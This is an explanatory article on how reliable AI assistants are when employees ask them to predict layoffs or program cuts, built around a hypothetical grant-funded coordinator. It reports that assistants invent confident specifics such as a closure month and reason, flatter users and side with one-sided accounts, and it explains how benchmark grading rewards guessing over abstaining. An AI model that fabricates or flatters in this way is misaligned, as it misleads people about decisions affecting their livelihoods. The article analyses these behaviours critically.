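# Asking an AI assistant to predict changes to your own job or program: how reliable the answers are

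## What the employee asks and what the assistant has to go on

Employees use AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude to do their work, and also ask them whether a layoff is coming, whether a promotion will come through, or whether the employer will keep paying for the project they run. The assistant usually has no access to the employer's budget or staffing plans, but it often gives a specific and confident answer.

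The correct answer to such a question nearly always depends on a private workplace fact, meaning a fact about one person's job or program that only people inside the organisation know, or that nobody has decided yet. ("Program" covers any project, funded scheme, benefit plan or course of training that a person works in or relies on.) How far to trust the assistant's answer depends first on whether the assistant had any way to learn that fact.

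### One question, three answers

Dana, a hypothetical employee, coordinates a grant-funded training program at a 400-person company. In December she asks a chat assistant, "Will my program be cut, and will I be laid off by June?" She gives no other information, such as the company's name or the terms of the grant.

The assistant might reply that the company will probably close the program in April, after its spring budget review, because management is shifting money toward automation. Dana mentioned no budget review or automation plan, so the month and the reason are both fabrications, even though they make the reply sound informed. Fabrications are specific claims with no support in the model's training data, the conversation or connected files. Much of the literature calls them hallucinations. If the program does close in April, the reply was a lucky guess, and Dana still had no good reason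 to rely on it in December.

The assistant could instead reason from the group Dana belongs to. It might reply that fewer than one employee in ten loses a job to layoffs in a typical half-year, and that jobs that depend on a grant are more exposed when the grant runs out. This answer uses a base rate, which is how often an event happens in a comparable group, without accounting for the person's own circumstances. The answer is honest but limited, because a coordinator in another town whose funder renewed the grant last week would get the same number.

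The third possibility is abstention, which means saying "I don't know" or "I can't tell from this." A good abstention would also name information that could help, such as the grant's end date, whether anyone has applied for renewal, and whether the grant or the company's general budget pays Dana's salary. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a test of whether models hold back when a question has no firm answer, uses the word more broadly to include replies that express uncertainty, add caveats or answer only part of the question. The narrower sense is more useful for Dana, because she would still be thinking about April after reading a paragraph about it that ended with a caveat.

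Assistants sometimes decline to answer personal questions. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes a user who wanted praise for their writing and eventually asked Claude to estimate their intelligence from it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a flattering reply, while a newer model, Mythos Preview, declined on the grounds that it had too little information to judge.

### Four kinds of question

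Questions about the future of a job differ in whether an answer exists and who knows it, even though they look similar.

| Kind of question | Dana's version | Does the answer exist? | Could the assistant reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fact already decided but secret | Is my program on management's list of cuts? | Yes, in a few people's heads and probably in a file | Only through access to that file, or if someone leaks it |
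| A decision not yet made | Will the funder renew the grant in March? | No | No; it can only estimate the odds |
| Another person's intentions | Does my manager want to keep me? | Partly, in the manager's mind, and it may change | Not directly; it can read only what the manager wrote or what Dana reports |
| A public trend | Are funders cutting training grants this year? | Largely, in published figures and news | Yes, if it can search the web |

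Dana's one sentence combines several of these. If management settled the matter in November, the answer is in a spreadsheet she can't open. If the decision depends on the funder's meeting in March, no document contains the answer. Kirichenko and colleagues similarly separate questions that lack a key detail from questions with no agreed answer, which stay unanswerable whatever details one adds. Their example of a missing detail is an owner who asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't give the dog's weight.

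Like the dog's weight, the list of cuts is a missing detail that someone could supply, but the outcome of the March meeting is still unknown. An assistant that abstains usefully would therefore tell Dana to ask someone about the list and to wait for the meeting. GPT-4o, o1 and the other models in that 2025 test handled unknown answers much better than missing details, but those models are now old, and their scores are not a guide to current assistants.

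Management can change a decision that is already on file. It can add a program to its list of planned changes in February, or remove one. An assistant that has read the file could therefore report accurately what the company planned in November and still be wrong about what happens in June.

Questions about someone's intentions carry a particular risk because the asker supplies all the evidence. In conversations about relationships, Anthropic found Claude agreeing outright that the other party was in the wrong when it had only the user's account, and helping people see romantic intent in ordinary friendliness because they had asked it to. Those conversations were about partners and friends rather than managers. But asking about a boss who has stopped answering emails is similar, since the assistant would have only Dana's worried description of him.

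### Where the assistant's information comes from

An assistant can get facts only from its training data, a web search, the conversation, and any memory or connected files the user or employer has switched on.

Training data is the text the model learned from. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* says the company uses publicly available internet content, material from partners, and information that users, human trainers and researchers provide or generate. The internet content comes only from freely accessible pages, so it does not include a 400-person company's draft budget. However, OpenAI may train on chats from personal accounts unless the user turns that setting off, so a colleague in finance who pasted the budget into a personal chat could have added it to a later model's training data. Even then, OpenAI says the model keeps adjusted numerical settings, not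 copies of the text.

A model's training data also ends at a cutoff date. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives a cutoff of July 2025 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and January 2026 for Claude Fable 5; the later Fable 5.1 has a cutoff of June 2026. If Dana's company froze hiring in October, the freeze is not in any of these models' training data.

Facts from after a model's training cutoff can reach it only through the context, which is everything it can read when it answers, namely the conversation, stored memories, retrieved files and any search results. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, reproduces an example from the standing instructions that Anthropic places ahead of conversations with Claude Opus 5. The instructions describe events around US export controls that came after the training cutoff, and they state that Claude knows of them "only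 from this notice".

Web search brings in recent public material, which may be enough for a question about trends. For a question about one employer, it mostly returns what people have already posted. *Job seekers are asking ChatGPT what it's really like to work* (Stoller, 2026) reports data from Indeed showing that about 70% of job seekers use generative AI to research employers. When they ask about company culture, roughly 40% of the sources cited come from the review and job sites Glassdoor and Indeed. Taylor Meadows, an adviser at Glassdoor, told Stoller that AI finds only what is already online. A search might turn up an anonymous review complaining that the training team is next to go, but although the review would be a real source, its claim would still be a rumour.

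The conversation contains only what Dana types. Pasting in the grant agreement would help a good deal, because the assistant could then make grounded claims, which restate or directly follow from something it was given. "The funding period ends on 30 June" would be grounded if the agreement gives that date, but "They will let you go on 30 June" would not be, because the company might move her to another budget.

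Memory lets an assistant draw on more than the current chat. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail as possible sources, depending on plan and region. ChatGPT can show which of these contributed to a reply, but OpenAI warns that the display may omit some factors. Only a connected assistant, one that can search a user's or company's email, files and calendars, has a realistic chance of finding out about a secret decision, and only if it has access to the relevant file.

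### How a language model produces the answer

A language model writes the assistant's answers. Given the text so far, it predicts which words, or pieces of words, are likely to come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. In OpenAI's example, "Instead of turning left, she turned ___", the next word could be "right", "around" or "back". The choice among plausible words is partly random, so the same question can get different answers on different tries.

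In Dana's case, once a reply has begun "The company will probably close the program in", the name of a month is a very likely continuation, and April fits as well as September does. The model can produce either one without any facts about her company. If she asks again in a new chat, she may get a different month, which would suggest that the first wasn't based on a fact. Getting April twice would prove little, because a model can produce the same guess every time.

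Developers build these predictive habits in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection, which is the source of most of its general information about grants, budgets and layoffs. In post-training, developers train the model to be a helpful assistant, largely by rewarding preferred answers. OpenAI describes the purpose of this stage as making the model safer and more usable. Neither stage gives the model information about Dana's employer, but both affect whether it answers her question with a date, an estimate or "I can't tell".

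When the answer includes a percentage, it matters whether the assistant is well calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match how often events happen. Events it gives a 20% chance, for example, should happen about 20% of the time. A single case can't show whether they do. If the assistant gives Dana a 20% chance of losing her job and she is still there in July, that outcome is consistent with 20%, but also with 5% or 40%. Checking calibration requires recorded forecasts and outcomes for many employees.

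### Who asks, and what researchers have tested

Many people ask chatbots about their careers. Anthropic sampled a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. About 38,000 of these, roughly 6%, sought personal guidance, and 26% of those, nearly 10,000, concerned professional and career matters. These figures cover only Claude users, and an automated classifier sorted the conversations. The career category includes questions about what to do, such as "Should I start looking for another job?", but may not include requests for a prediction, such as "Will I be laid off?", so it is unclear how many people ask for one.

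Similarly, in a survey by the career site Resume.org, around 40% of 8,647 full-time US employees said they rely more on ChatGPT than on their manager to answer questions about work, as did 49% of Gen Z respondents (Morse, 2025, *Here's why Gen Z would rather go to ChatGPT for career advice*). This is a commercial poll, and "questions about work" covers a lot besides job security. Still, employees have reason to worry about job security. *U.S. Workers Continue to Report Downsizing* (James and Pendell) reports that about 21% of US employees said in early 2026 that their employer was reducing its workforce, though 34% said theirs was expanding.

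Evidence on how good the answers are is harder to find. The ideal experiment would collect questions like Dana's from real employees, record the assistant's predictions, and check them in June. Most of the available evidence comes from closely related tasks instead.

*HouseholdBench* (Huang, Ferreras Garrucho and colleagues, 2026) tests 13 language models against answers that people gave in US household surveys. One of its 32 tasks resembles Dana's question. The model is given an employed person's age, education, state, household, hours and type of employer, along with recent national economic figures, but nothing about the employer's finances or plans. It predicts whether the person will be employed, unemployed or out of the labour force a month later, and the researchers check the prediction against the person's survey answer. Dana asks about six months rather than one. The task also doesn't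 separate layoffs from resignations, and nobody in it is asking about themselves.

On the benchmark's nine tasks with categories as answers, the best language model, Fable 5.1, scored 0.413 on a measure where 1 is perfect and rare outcomes count as much as common ones. Always predicting no change scored 0.315, and a conventional statistical model trained separately for each task scored 0.432. So the language models do make some use of general facts about a person, but they also lean heavily toward the most common outcome, usually the status quo. In a companion task about unemployed workers, half were still unemployed a month later, but three leading models predicted this for 94% to 100% of them.

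That is the opposite of the invented April closure. The difference may come from the task, since a model can make up a budget review when answering a worried employee in an open chat, but not when a benchmark limits it to one of three labels. Huang and colleagues also found no general drop in performance on data released after the models' training cutoffs. They suggest this is because training data rarely include individual households' outcomes, and the same is probably true of private workplace facts.

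Two other studies address parts of Dana's question. *LifeSentence* (2026) presents a language model, built on surveys that follow the same people for years, that predicts the next event in a person's life, including job changes. When it predicts the right type of event, it gets the person's age at the event to within 1.15 years, compared with 1.78 years or worse for the other methods tested. That is good accuracy for a life history, but far too coarse to predict whether something will happen by June. *How AI Forecasts AI Jobs* (2025) tested how well somewhat older chat models forecast public trends in the labour market, and found that a simple moving average of recent figures remained a strong competitor over short horizons.

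## How far one person's job changes can be predicted

Dana's assistant could be far better than any model in those tests and still be unable to determine whether her program is on the list, because its answer is limited by the information it has.

### The information limit

Let Y be the fact Dana wants to know, which is whether she will lose her job by June. Let C be everything the model can draw on, meaning its training data and its context together, and let A be its answer. The model computes A from C, with some chance in the choice of words, and that chance has no connection to Dana's employer. So Y can affect A only by way of C. A theorem of information theory, the data processing inequality, then gives:

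I(Y; A) ≤ I(Y; C)

Here I stands for mutual information, which measures how much, on average, learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The formula means that no processing can make the answer more informative about Dana's job than the material that went into it.

Imagine two Danas at companies that look the same from outside. One Dana's program is on management's list of programs to close, and the other's isn't. If both type the same question into the same assistant, it receives identical text, so over many tries it will predict an April closure equally often for each. A model that reasons for an hour might write a more thoughtful reply, but it still can't tell whose program is on the list.

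The limit is usually above zero, because C tends to contain some indirect evidence, such as Dana's industry or the tone of an email she pasted in. Better models get more out of such evidence. If she adds the grant agreement, the assistant may notice a clause she overlooked that lets the funder withdraw at 30 days' notice. Forecasting public events well takes the same skill, but the model also has public evidence to work with.

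People are subject to the limit too. Until the funder meets in March, even Dana's finance director can only estimate the outcome.

### Starting from a base rate

When C contains nothing particular to Dana, the best available answer is a base rate. Hardt and Recht (2021) describe an early example in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, a table that the astronomer Edmund Halley built in 1693 from records of births and deaths in the city of Breslau. It lists 445 people aged 40 and 436 aged 41, so the chance of dying within a year at 40 was about 2%. Halley could calculate this without knowing anything about any particular 40-year-old, but he could not tell from the table which nine would die.

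For job loss in the United States, the nearest equivalent is a monthly government survey of employers. It put layoffs and discharges at 1% of employment in October 2026, which Irwin (2026), in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*, describes as near historic lows. If Dana has a 1% chance of losing her job each month, she has a 99% chance of keeping it, and she has to keep it six times in a row:

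1 − 0.99⁶ ≈ 0.059

That is a chance of about 6% by June. The result depends heavily on which group she is compared with. The table below shows the results of applying the same formula to July 2026 rates from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026).

| Group | Layoffs and discharges in July 2026 | Chance over six months at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| All US employees outside farming | 1.0% | 5.9% |
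| Private workplaces with 250 to 999 employees | 1.3% | 7.6% |
| Professional and business services | 1.9% | 10.9% |
| Private educational services | 0.9% | 5.3% |
| Government | 0.4% | 2.4% |
| Finance and insurance | 0.2% | 1.2% |

Choosing the wrong group can be expensive. Hardt and Recht recount that in 1692 the English king sold life annuities at the same price to buyers of every age, undercharging the young and overcharging the old. Dana belongs to several groups. If her company occupies a single site, its size suggests about 8%, while its industry could suggest half that or more. The survey has no category for coordinators of grant-funded training. An assistant that answers "about 6%" has therefore chosen a group for her and should name it.

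These figures are rough in other ways. The survey counts firings for cause and the end of seasonal and short-term jobs as layoffs and discharges, so the figures probably overstate the risk for a permanent employee in good standing. The rate also varies from month to month. In finance and insurance it was 0.5% in June, which would raise the six-month figure from 1.2% to 3%. And the formula spreads the risk evenly over the months, whereas much of Dana's risk may fall in the month when her grant runs out.

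The survey is little help with other job changes because it excludes promotions and transfers within a workplace, and it counts people leaving payrolls, not programs closing. Dana could get a better base rate for her program by asking the funder how many of its training grants it renewed in the past few years.

### What one clue adds

Suppose Dana now tells the assistant that her company froze hiring in October. How much this should change the estimate depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how common hiring freezes are among people who later lose their jobs, divided by how common they are among people who keep them. If, for example, 30% of people who lose their jobs and 10% of people who keep them work under a hiring freeze, the ratio is 3.

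The calculation uses odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

odds after the clue = odds before the clue × likelihood ratio

A 5.9% chance corresponds to odds of about 0.062. Multiplying by 3 gives odds of 0.186, or a chance of about 16%. The freeze has nearly tripled Dana's risk, but she will probably still have her job in June.

The ratio is the weak point. A sound figure would come from records of what happened to staff at many employers, with and without freezes. Without such records, an assistant that uses a ratio of 3 is guessing, even if its arithmetic is correct.

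It is easy to count the same evidence twice. Suppose Dana's company has also banned travel. If she treats the ban as separate evidence with its own ratio of 3, her estimate rises from 16% to 36%. But if the finance department bans travel every time it freezes hiring, the ban adds no information and the estimate stays at 16%. Worried people tend to collect clues like these, and an assistant given a list of them may multiply the ratios without checking whether the clues share a cause.

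Clues can also lower the estimate. A grant renewal would cut it from 16% to below 4% if renewals were a fifth as common among people who lose their jobs as among people who keep them.

Dana can test her fears by working out how much evidence would justify them. To go from a 6% to a 60% chance of losing her job, she would need evidence that, taken together, is about 24 times as likely if she is going to lose it as if she isn't. A hiring freeze and a boss who has stopped answering emails are unlikely to be that strong, but seeing her name on a draft layoff list might be.

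### The cost of naming a month and a reason

The invented reply in December included a month and a reason. Each added detail can only make a prediction less likely to be true, because every detail has to be right.

Take the 16% from the hiring freeze as a starting point. If each of the six months is equally likely, the chance that Dana loses her job in April in particular is a sixth of that. If there is also an even chance that automation is the reason, given that she does lose it, the chance of the whole story is:

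0.157 × 1/6 × 1/2 ≈ 0.013

The reply "the company will let you go in April to pay for automation" has about a 1.3% chance of being right, even after allowing for the freeze. Dana may well find it more convincing than a reply of "about 16%", because people who know something usually know the details.

Evidence can justify adding a detail to a prediction. If the grant agreement ends funding on 30 June, then June carries more than a sixth of the risk. If it carries half, and the end of the grant is almost certain to be the reason, the June story has a chance of almost 8%. That is still low, but it is six times the chance of the April story, and Dana can check the date in the grant agreement.

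### What happened when researchers tried to predict layoffs

Dana's few sentences are thin evidence. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) tested how well forecasters could do with a full life history by running a contest, the Fragile Families Challenge, which they describe in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. The contest used a long-running study of families in large US cities who had a child around the year 2000. Contestants received 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, collected between the child's birth and age nine. They had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including whether the child's main caregiver had been laid off and whether the caregiver had taken part in job training.

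The organisers gave contestants the true outcomes for half the families, to build models with, and kept back the rest for scoring. They received 160 valid submissions, many of which used machine learning. They reported scores as R², which compares a forecaster's errors with those of someone who predicts the average for everybody:

R² = 1 − (sum of the forecaster's squared errors) / (sum of squared errors from predicting the average)

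A perfect forecaster scores 1. A forecaster who does no better than the average scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. For a yes-or-no outcome such as a layoff, the forecast is a probability, and the outcome counts as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't.

The best submissions scored about 0.2 for the child's school grades and for the family's material hardship. For the other four outcomes, including layoff and job training, the best scores were about 0.05. A simple model did nearly as well with four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the child's birth, and an earlier measure of the outcome or of something close to it.

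A score of 0.05 is low, but a forecast with that score still carries some information. *The InterModel Vigorish* reports that 21% of caregivers in the contest's training data had been laid off and 23% had taken part in job training. A forecaster who correctly sorted caregivers into two equal groups, one with a 12% risk of layoff and the other with a 30% risk, would score about 0.05. A charity could use that sorting to decide where to offer help, but a caregiver who wanted to know whether her own job was safe would learn only that her risk was somewhat above or below average.

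Dana's hiring freeze would score even lower on this measure. With the assumed figures of 30% and 10%, a forecaster who knew only whether each employee's company had a freeze would score about 0.02, although the freeze separates people with a 16% risk from people with a 5% risk. The comparison between the two scores is rough, because R² is hard to compare between events that aren't equally common. But in both cases, the clue is useful and still leaves most of the variation in outcomes unexplained.

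In the contest, errors on layoffs were large for families that had experienced one and small for the rest, as happens when a model gives nearly everyone a low risk. The forecasts therefore failed for the people who most needed a warning. The submissions were also much closer to one another than to the actual outcomes. If Dana asks three assistants and all of them say her job is safe, they may agree because they reason alike from the same general facts.

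The contest ended in 2017. In October 2026, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues reported a bigger effort with the same families in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*. They predicted 484 outcomes and trained up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of the outcomes the selected model did no better than predicting the average. Using the best single variable instead of the full procedure typically lowered R² by only 0.01.

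The outcomes that could be predicted well were mostly things that change slowly. Household income scored 0.53, and one earlier variable predicted it as well as the full procedure. Composite measures, such as a hardship scale built from 11 questions, were also easier to predict than single answers, with a median score of 0.06 against 0.02. Cantrell and colleagues had expected this, because chance variation in individual answers tends to cancel out in a total. This is also a reason to trust a prediction that money will be tight at your company next year more than a prediction that your program will close.

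They did not try to predict layoffs because the survey did not ask some people about them. Their results therefore apply to life outcomes in general, and the evidence on layoffs still comes from the earlier contest.

### Six years ahead or six months

This research may not apply to Dana, because the researchers used facts from age nine to predict events at age 15. She is asking about the next six months, which may be easier to predict.

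In some ways it should be. Cantrell and colleagues accept that accuracy probably falls as the gap grows, though they say nobody has yet established how fast. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, help to show which part of the problem a shorter gap would solve. They interviewed 40 of the families to find out why the contest's best model had been wrong about some of the children, and they divided its errors into two parts:

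expected squared error = irreducible error + learning error

Learning error comes from the forecaster's method, and more data or a better model can reduce it. Irreducible error arises when people who look identical in the data, like the two Danas with identical chats, go on to have different outcomes. It shrinks only if the forecaster gets different information or a different question.

One source of irreducible error is events that happen after the data are collected. A boy the researchers call Charles had a predicted grade average of 3.15 but reported 1.75. He attended an online school, and that term he was working in the basement, where he often played video games. His mother stopped this, and his grades recovered. No survey at age nine could have included this. Over six months there is less time for such events, so Dana's forecaster has an advantage over the contestants.

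A prediction can also be wrong because it depends on a fact that already exists but that nobody has recorded in the data. Predicting closer to the event helps much less in this case. Management's list was in the spreadsheet in November, but an assistant without access to it has no more information about the list the day before the announcement than it had six months earlier.

Layoffs are also rarer over a short period. About a fifth of the caregivers had been through a layoff, compared with about 6% of employees in Dana's half-year. Someone who tells every employee "you will keep your job" will be right about 94% of the time without knowing anything about them, so a high rate of correct answers is poor evidence of skill. Huang and colleagues tested one-month forecasts, which are closer to Dana's question. Across their nine category tasks, the best language model did only modestly better than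 a forecast of "no change".

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) cautions that low scores in the contest don't by themselves prove that life outcomes are unpredictable, because the sample may have been too small or the survey may have missed the features that mattered. Dana's layoff, for example, may be quite predictable to the three people who wrote the list. The contest does show how little a forecaster can predict from background facts about a person, which are most of what a chat assistant gets.

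### What employees themselves can predict

Employees know things about their workplace that no survey or chat contains. Dana can see which vacancies stay unfilled and whether anyone has booked rooms for the autumn course. There is some evidence that this kind of knowledge can help predict changes to a person's job.

*Perceptions of Job Insecurity in Switzerland* reviews work by the economists Dickerson and Green, who found that workers' estimates of their own chance of losing their jobs are informative. Numerical answers predicted later job loss better than answers on a verbal scale, partly because a phrase like "fairly secure" means different things to different people. It would therefore help Dana to write down her own estimate as a number before she asks the assistant for one.

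Research on births and adoptions supports this. Cantrell and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which a small survey gave better predictions than a very large set of official records, mainly because the survey had asked people whether they intended to have children. The comparison with layoffs is loose, since people have much more control over having a child than over keeping a job. A layoff depends on the employer's intentions, and Dana has little evidence of those.

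Workers adjust their expectations when they see warning signs. *Furloughing*, a study of the UK labour market early in the coronavirus pandemic, asked people in work how likely they were to lose their jobs before August. Those on furlough, a form of temporary paid leave, put the chance 15 percentage points higher on average than otherwise similar workers did. People with less secure contracts were also more pessimistic. These comparisons don't show whether workers adjusted by the right amount.

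If the assistant knows only what Dana has told it about her workplace, it can still supply a base rate, correct her arithmetic and point out that two of her clues reflect the same fact. If it then reports a much higher risk than she had estimated, she can ask which fact accounts for the difference. If it can't name one, her own estimate is the better one to rely on.

### Layoff notices and other public signals

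The law sometimes requires employers to disclose planned job cuts. In the United States, the federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act requires most private employers with at least 100 full-time employees to give 60 days' written notice of a plant closing or mass layoff to the state and to the workers or their union. Many states publish these notices online, and an assistant with web search can find a published notice and base its answer on it.

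If Dana's company announced that it was cutting 140 of the 400 jobs at her site, her base rate would rise from about 6% to 35%, before anyone considered what she does there. If the announcement listed the affected job titles, she might not need a forecast.

The absence of a notice is much less informative. At a single site with 400 full-time employees, a layoff generally counts as a mass layoff only if at least a third of them, more than 130 people, lose their jobs. Closing a single unit counts only if 50 or more people lose their jobs. A training program with eight staff could close without triggering either rule. Even a mass layoff in mid-April requires no notice until mid-February, so Dana's assistant would be wrong to tell her in December that finding no notice is reassuring.

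News that an employer is shrinking is a weaker signal than a notice. In the survey James and Pendell reported, about 21% of US employees said early in 2026 that their employer was reducing its workforce. At 1% a month, about 6% of employees lose their jobs to layoffs and discharges over half a year. Even if all those losses fell on the 21%, only about 28% of that group would lose their jobs. This is a rough upper limit, because other employers dismiss people too. It is also an average for the group, and some companies cut far more deeply than others, so the share at any one firm could be higher. But if Dana knows only that her company is downsizing, she is still more likely than not to be working there in June.

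## Why training favours a specific guess over "I don't know"

An assistant that has only Dana's question can honestly give her a base rate or say that it can't tell. It may instead invent an April closure, partly because of how developers train and test language models.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that pretraining leaves a model prone to writing plausible falsehoods, and that the tests used to guide later development reward it for guessing. A revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Nature* with new experiments.

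"Why Language Models Hallucinate" opens by asking DeepSeek-V3, an openly available Chinese model, for co-author Adam Kalai's date of birth and telling it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong because Kalai was born in autumn.

### Telling true statements from false ones

The argument about pretraining compares writing true statements with recognising them. Imagine a pile of plausible statements. Half are true and come from the same source as the training text, and half are falsehoods picked at random. Kalai and colleagues call the task of sorting this pile the Is-It-Valid problem. A language model can do the sorting because it gives every text a probability, so anything above a cutoff counts as true and anything else as false. They prove that a model that sorts badly must also write falsehoods:

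err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- **err** is the chance that a statement the model writes is false.
- **err_iiv** is the share of the pile that the model sorts wrongly, with the cutoff set at 1/|E|.
- **|V|** and **|E|** are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements among all the plausible ones. Their ratio is small when there are many ways to be wrong for each way to be right.
- **δ** measures poor calibration. It compares how often the model writes the statements above the cutoff with how often those statements occur in real text.

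Pretraining tends to keep δ small. If δ were large, the model could predict its training text better just by raising or lowering the probabilities of all the statements above the cutoff together.

The proof considers two kinds of sorting mistake. The first is accepting a falsehood, which happens only if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Each falsehood makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the pile, so this mistake adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv. The second is rejecting true statements because their probabilities fall below that cutoff. A calibrated model writes low-probability statements about as often as they occur in real text. But true statements below the cutoff can make up at most |V|/|E| of what it writes, so the rest of its low-probability output must be false.

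Birthdays show how strong the bound can be. Take a group of people whose birthdays never appear in the training text, and a model that spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Every statement then falls just below the cutoff, so the model rejects the whole pile and is wrong about half of it. Each person has one correct date and 364 incorrect ones, and δ is zero because nothing is above the cutoff:

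err ≥ 2 × 0.5 − 1/364 − 0 ≈ 0.997

Guessing evenly among 365 dates does in fact fail about 99.7% of the time.

### Facts that appear only once

The bound grew out of an earlier result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024). That paper considers arbitrary facts, which no rule can predict, such as who ate a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. A model can work out that 572 is less than 120,523 without having seen the comparison before, but it can't work out an arbitrary fact this way.

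They estimated how many such facts the training data miss by counting the ones that appear exactly once, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of a birdwatcher's sightings are of species seen only once, then about a fifth of future sightings will probably be of new species. Likewise, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a calibrated base model, which has had only pretraining, should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This gives no reason to expect errors about capital cities, which appear many times.

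Kalai and colleagues extended this result to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". Their full version subtracts several corrections, one of which shrinks from about 12 percentage points for a million training examples to half a point for a billion. They also show that a calibrated model can bring its error rate down to roughly the once-seen rate, so nobody could prove a much higher minimum.

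In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relationship by controlling how often each fact appeared in training. They first used statements about films to train bigram models, which choose each word based only on the previous one. As the share of facts that appeared only once rose from 0 to 100%, the share of false statements in their output rose from about 0 to about 50%. The theorem allows this slower rise because it subtracts miscalibration, which also increased.

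They then trained four small, older language models on 10,000 invented biographies that included each person's job title and employer. Again, the models fabricated less when fewer facts appeared only once. Repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training cut one model's false statements by about 40%. Miao and Kearns suggest that the repetition made the model overconfident about those facts, so it was less likely to draw on facts it had barely learned. The timing mattered, since late repetition increased fabrication in two of the four models. Repeating facts could make a model less likely to make something up about Dana's program, but it couldn't supply a closure date that was never in the data.

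### How the theorem applies to a private workplace fact

The once-seen rate covers facts that appear exactly once in the training data, but whether Dana's program will close doesn't appear there at all. The rate also describes a whole class of facts, so it doesn't give an error rate for her question. The training data do contain many reports of other programs closing. Kalai and Vempala identify public meeting notes as a likely place to find facts mentioned nowhere else. From such text a model can learn that reports of closures usually give a month and a reason, without learning anything about her company.

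The sorting problem is more relevant. Nothing in the data separates "the program will close in April" from "the program will close in September". Suppose the program will close within the next 12 months, with every month equally likely. One month is right and 11 are wrong, so the bound is 1 − 1/11, or about 91%. If the answer must also give a reason, there are more ways to be wrong and the bound rises.

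For a yes-or-no question, the formula gives only an error rate of at least zero, because there is one right answer and one wrong one, so |V|/|E| is 1. Kalai and colleagues prove separately that on multiple-choice questions with two choices, a model's error rate can't be lower than the best sorting error that models of its type can achieve. If a model has only a 6% base rate for layoffs to go on, that minimum is 6%, the error rate of always answering "no". The theory is therefore a strong reason to distrust an invented month, but only a weak reason to distrust a "no".

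The proof fits Dana's case imperfectly. It assumes that each question has a fixed set of correct answers, which excludes cases like the two Danas, whose chats are identical but whose correct answers differ. Kalai and colleagues leave such hidden context for later work. The proof also treats only false statements as errors, so a lucky guess of April would count as valid.

The theorem also doesn't show that assistants must fabricate. It applies to calibrated base models, and a model can abstain. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know", so it never makes a factual error. The bound allows this because the system's δ is large, since it writes "I don't know" far more often than people do in ordinary text. This makes it a poor predictor of text, but Dana doesn't need it to predict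 text well. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the research for general readers, also says hallucinations are avoidable, but that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no available answer.

### Why grading rewards a guess

Post-training could teach a model to abstain, and it does reduce fabrication. Kalai and colleagues argue that models still fabricate because most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right therefore scores better on average than abstaining.

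"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies out of ten. Its instructions suggest a 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help the user, and a 5 or 6 for a fair reply that contains fabrications.

Ranking models by accuracy alone can put a model that guesses ahead of one that abstains more often, as happened with two OpenAI models. On SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions, o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and almost never abstained. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and gave no answer to the rest. o4-mini had the higher accuracy, but it also made more than three times as many errors. When Kalai and colleagues told both models to guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8% and it moved into the lead, so its lower score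 had come largely from abstaining.

Developers use such scores to choose training data, methods and finished models, so a preference for guessing can spread beyond the tests. This part of the case is an argument about incentives, as Kalai and colleagues didn't train otherwise identical models under different grading rules to see which made things up more often.

### Charging for wrong answers

Their remedy is to penalise wrong answers and tell the model the size of the penalty. Each question states a confidence threshold, t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If an answer has a chance p of being right, its expected score is:

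p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero exactly when p is greater than t, so the penalty works as intended. At t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. The 2025 version of the paper misprints the penalty as 2, which would make guessing worthwhile at any confidence above two-thirds, but the 2026 version has the correct figure.

The table applies the rule to Dana, using the 16% risk that followed from her company's hiring freeze.

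| Reply | Chance of being right | Score under ordinary grading | Score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You will be laid off by June" | 16% | 0.16 | −2.36 |
| "You will be laid off in April to pay for automation" | 1.3% | 0.01 | −2.95 |
| "You will not be laid off by June" | 84% | 0.84 | +0.36 |
| "I can't tell" | – | 0 | 0 |

Under ordinary grading, even the April story scores better than "I can't tell", but "you will not be laid off" scores best. So this kind of grading is a better explanation for why a model answers at all than for why it would predict a layoff. If Dana instead asks when her program will close, her question assumes a closure, and the best-scoring reply is whichever month seems most likely.

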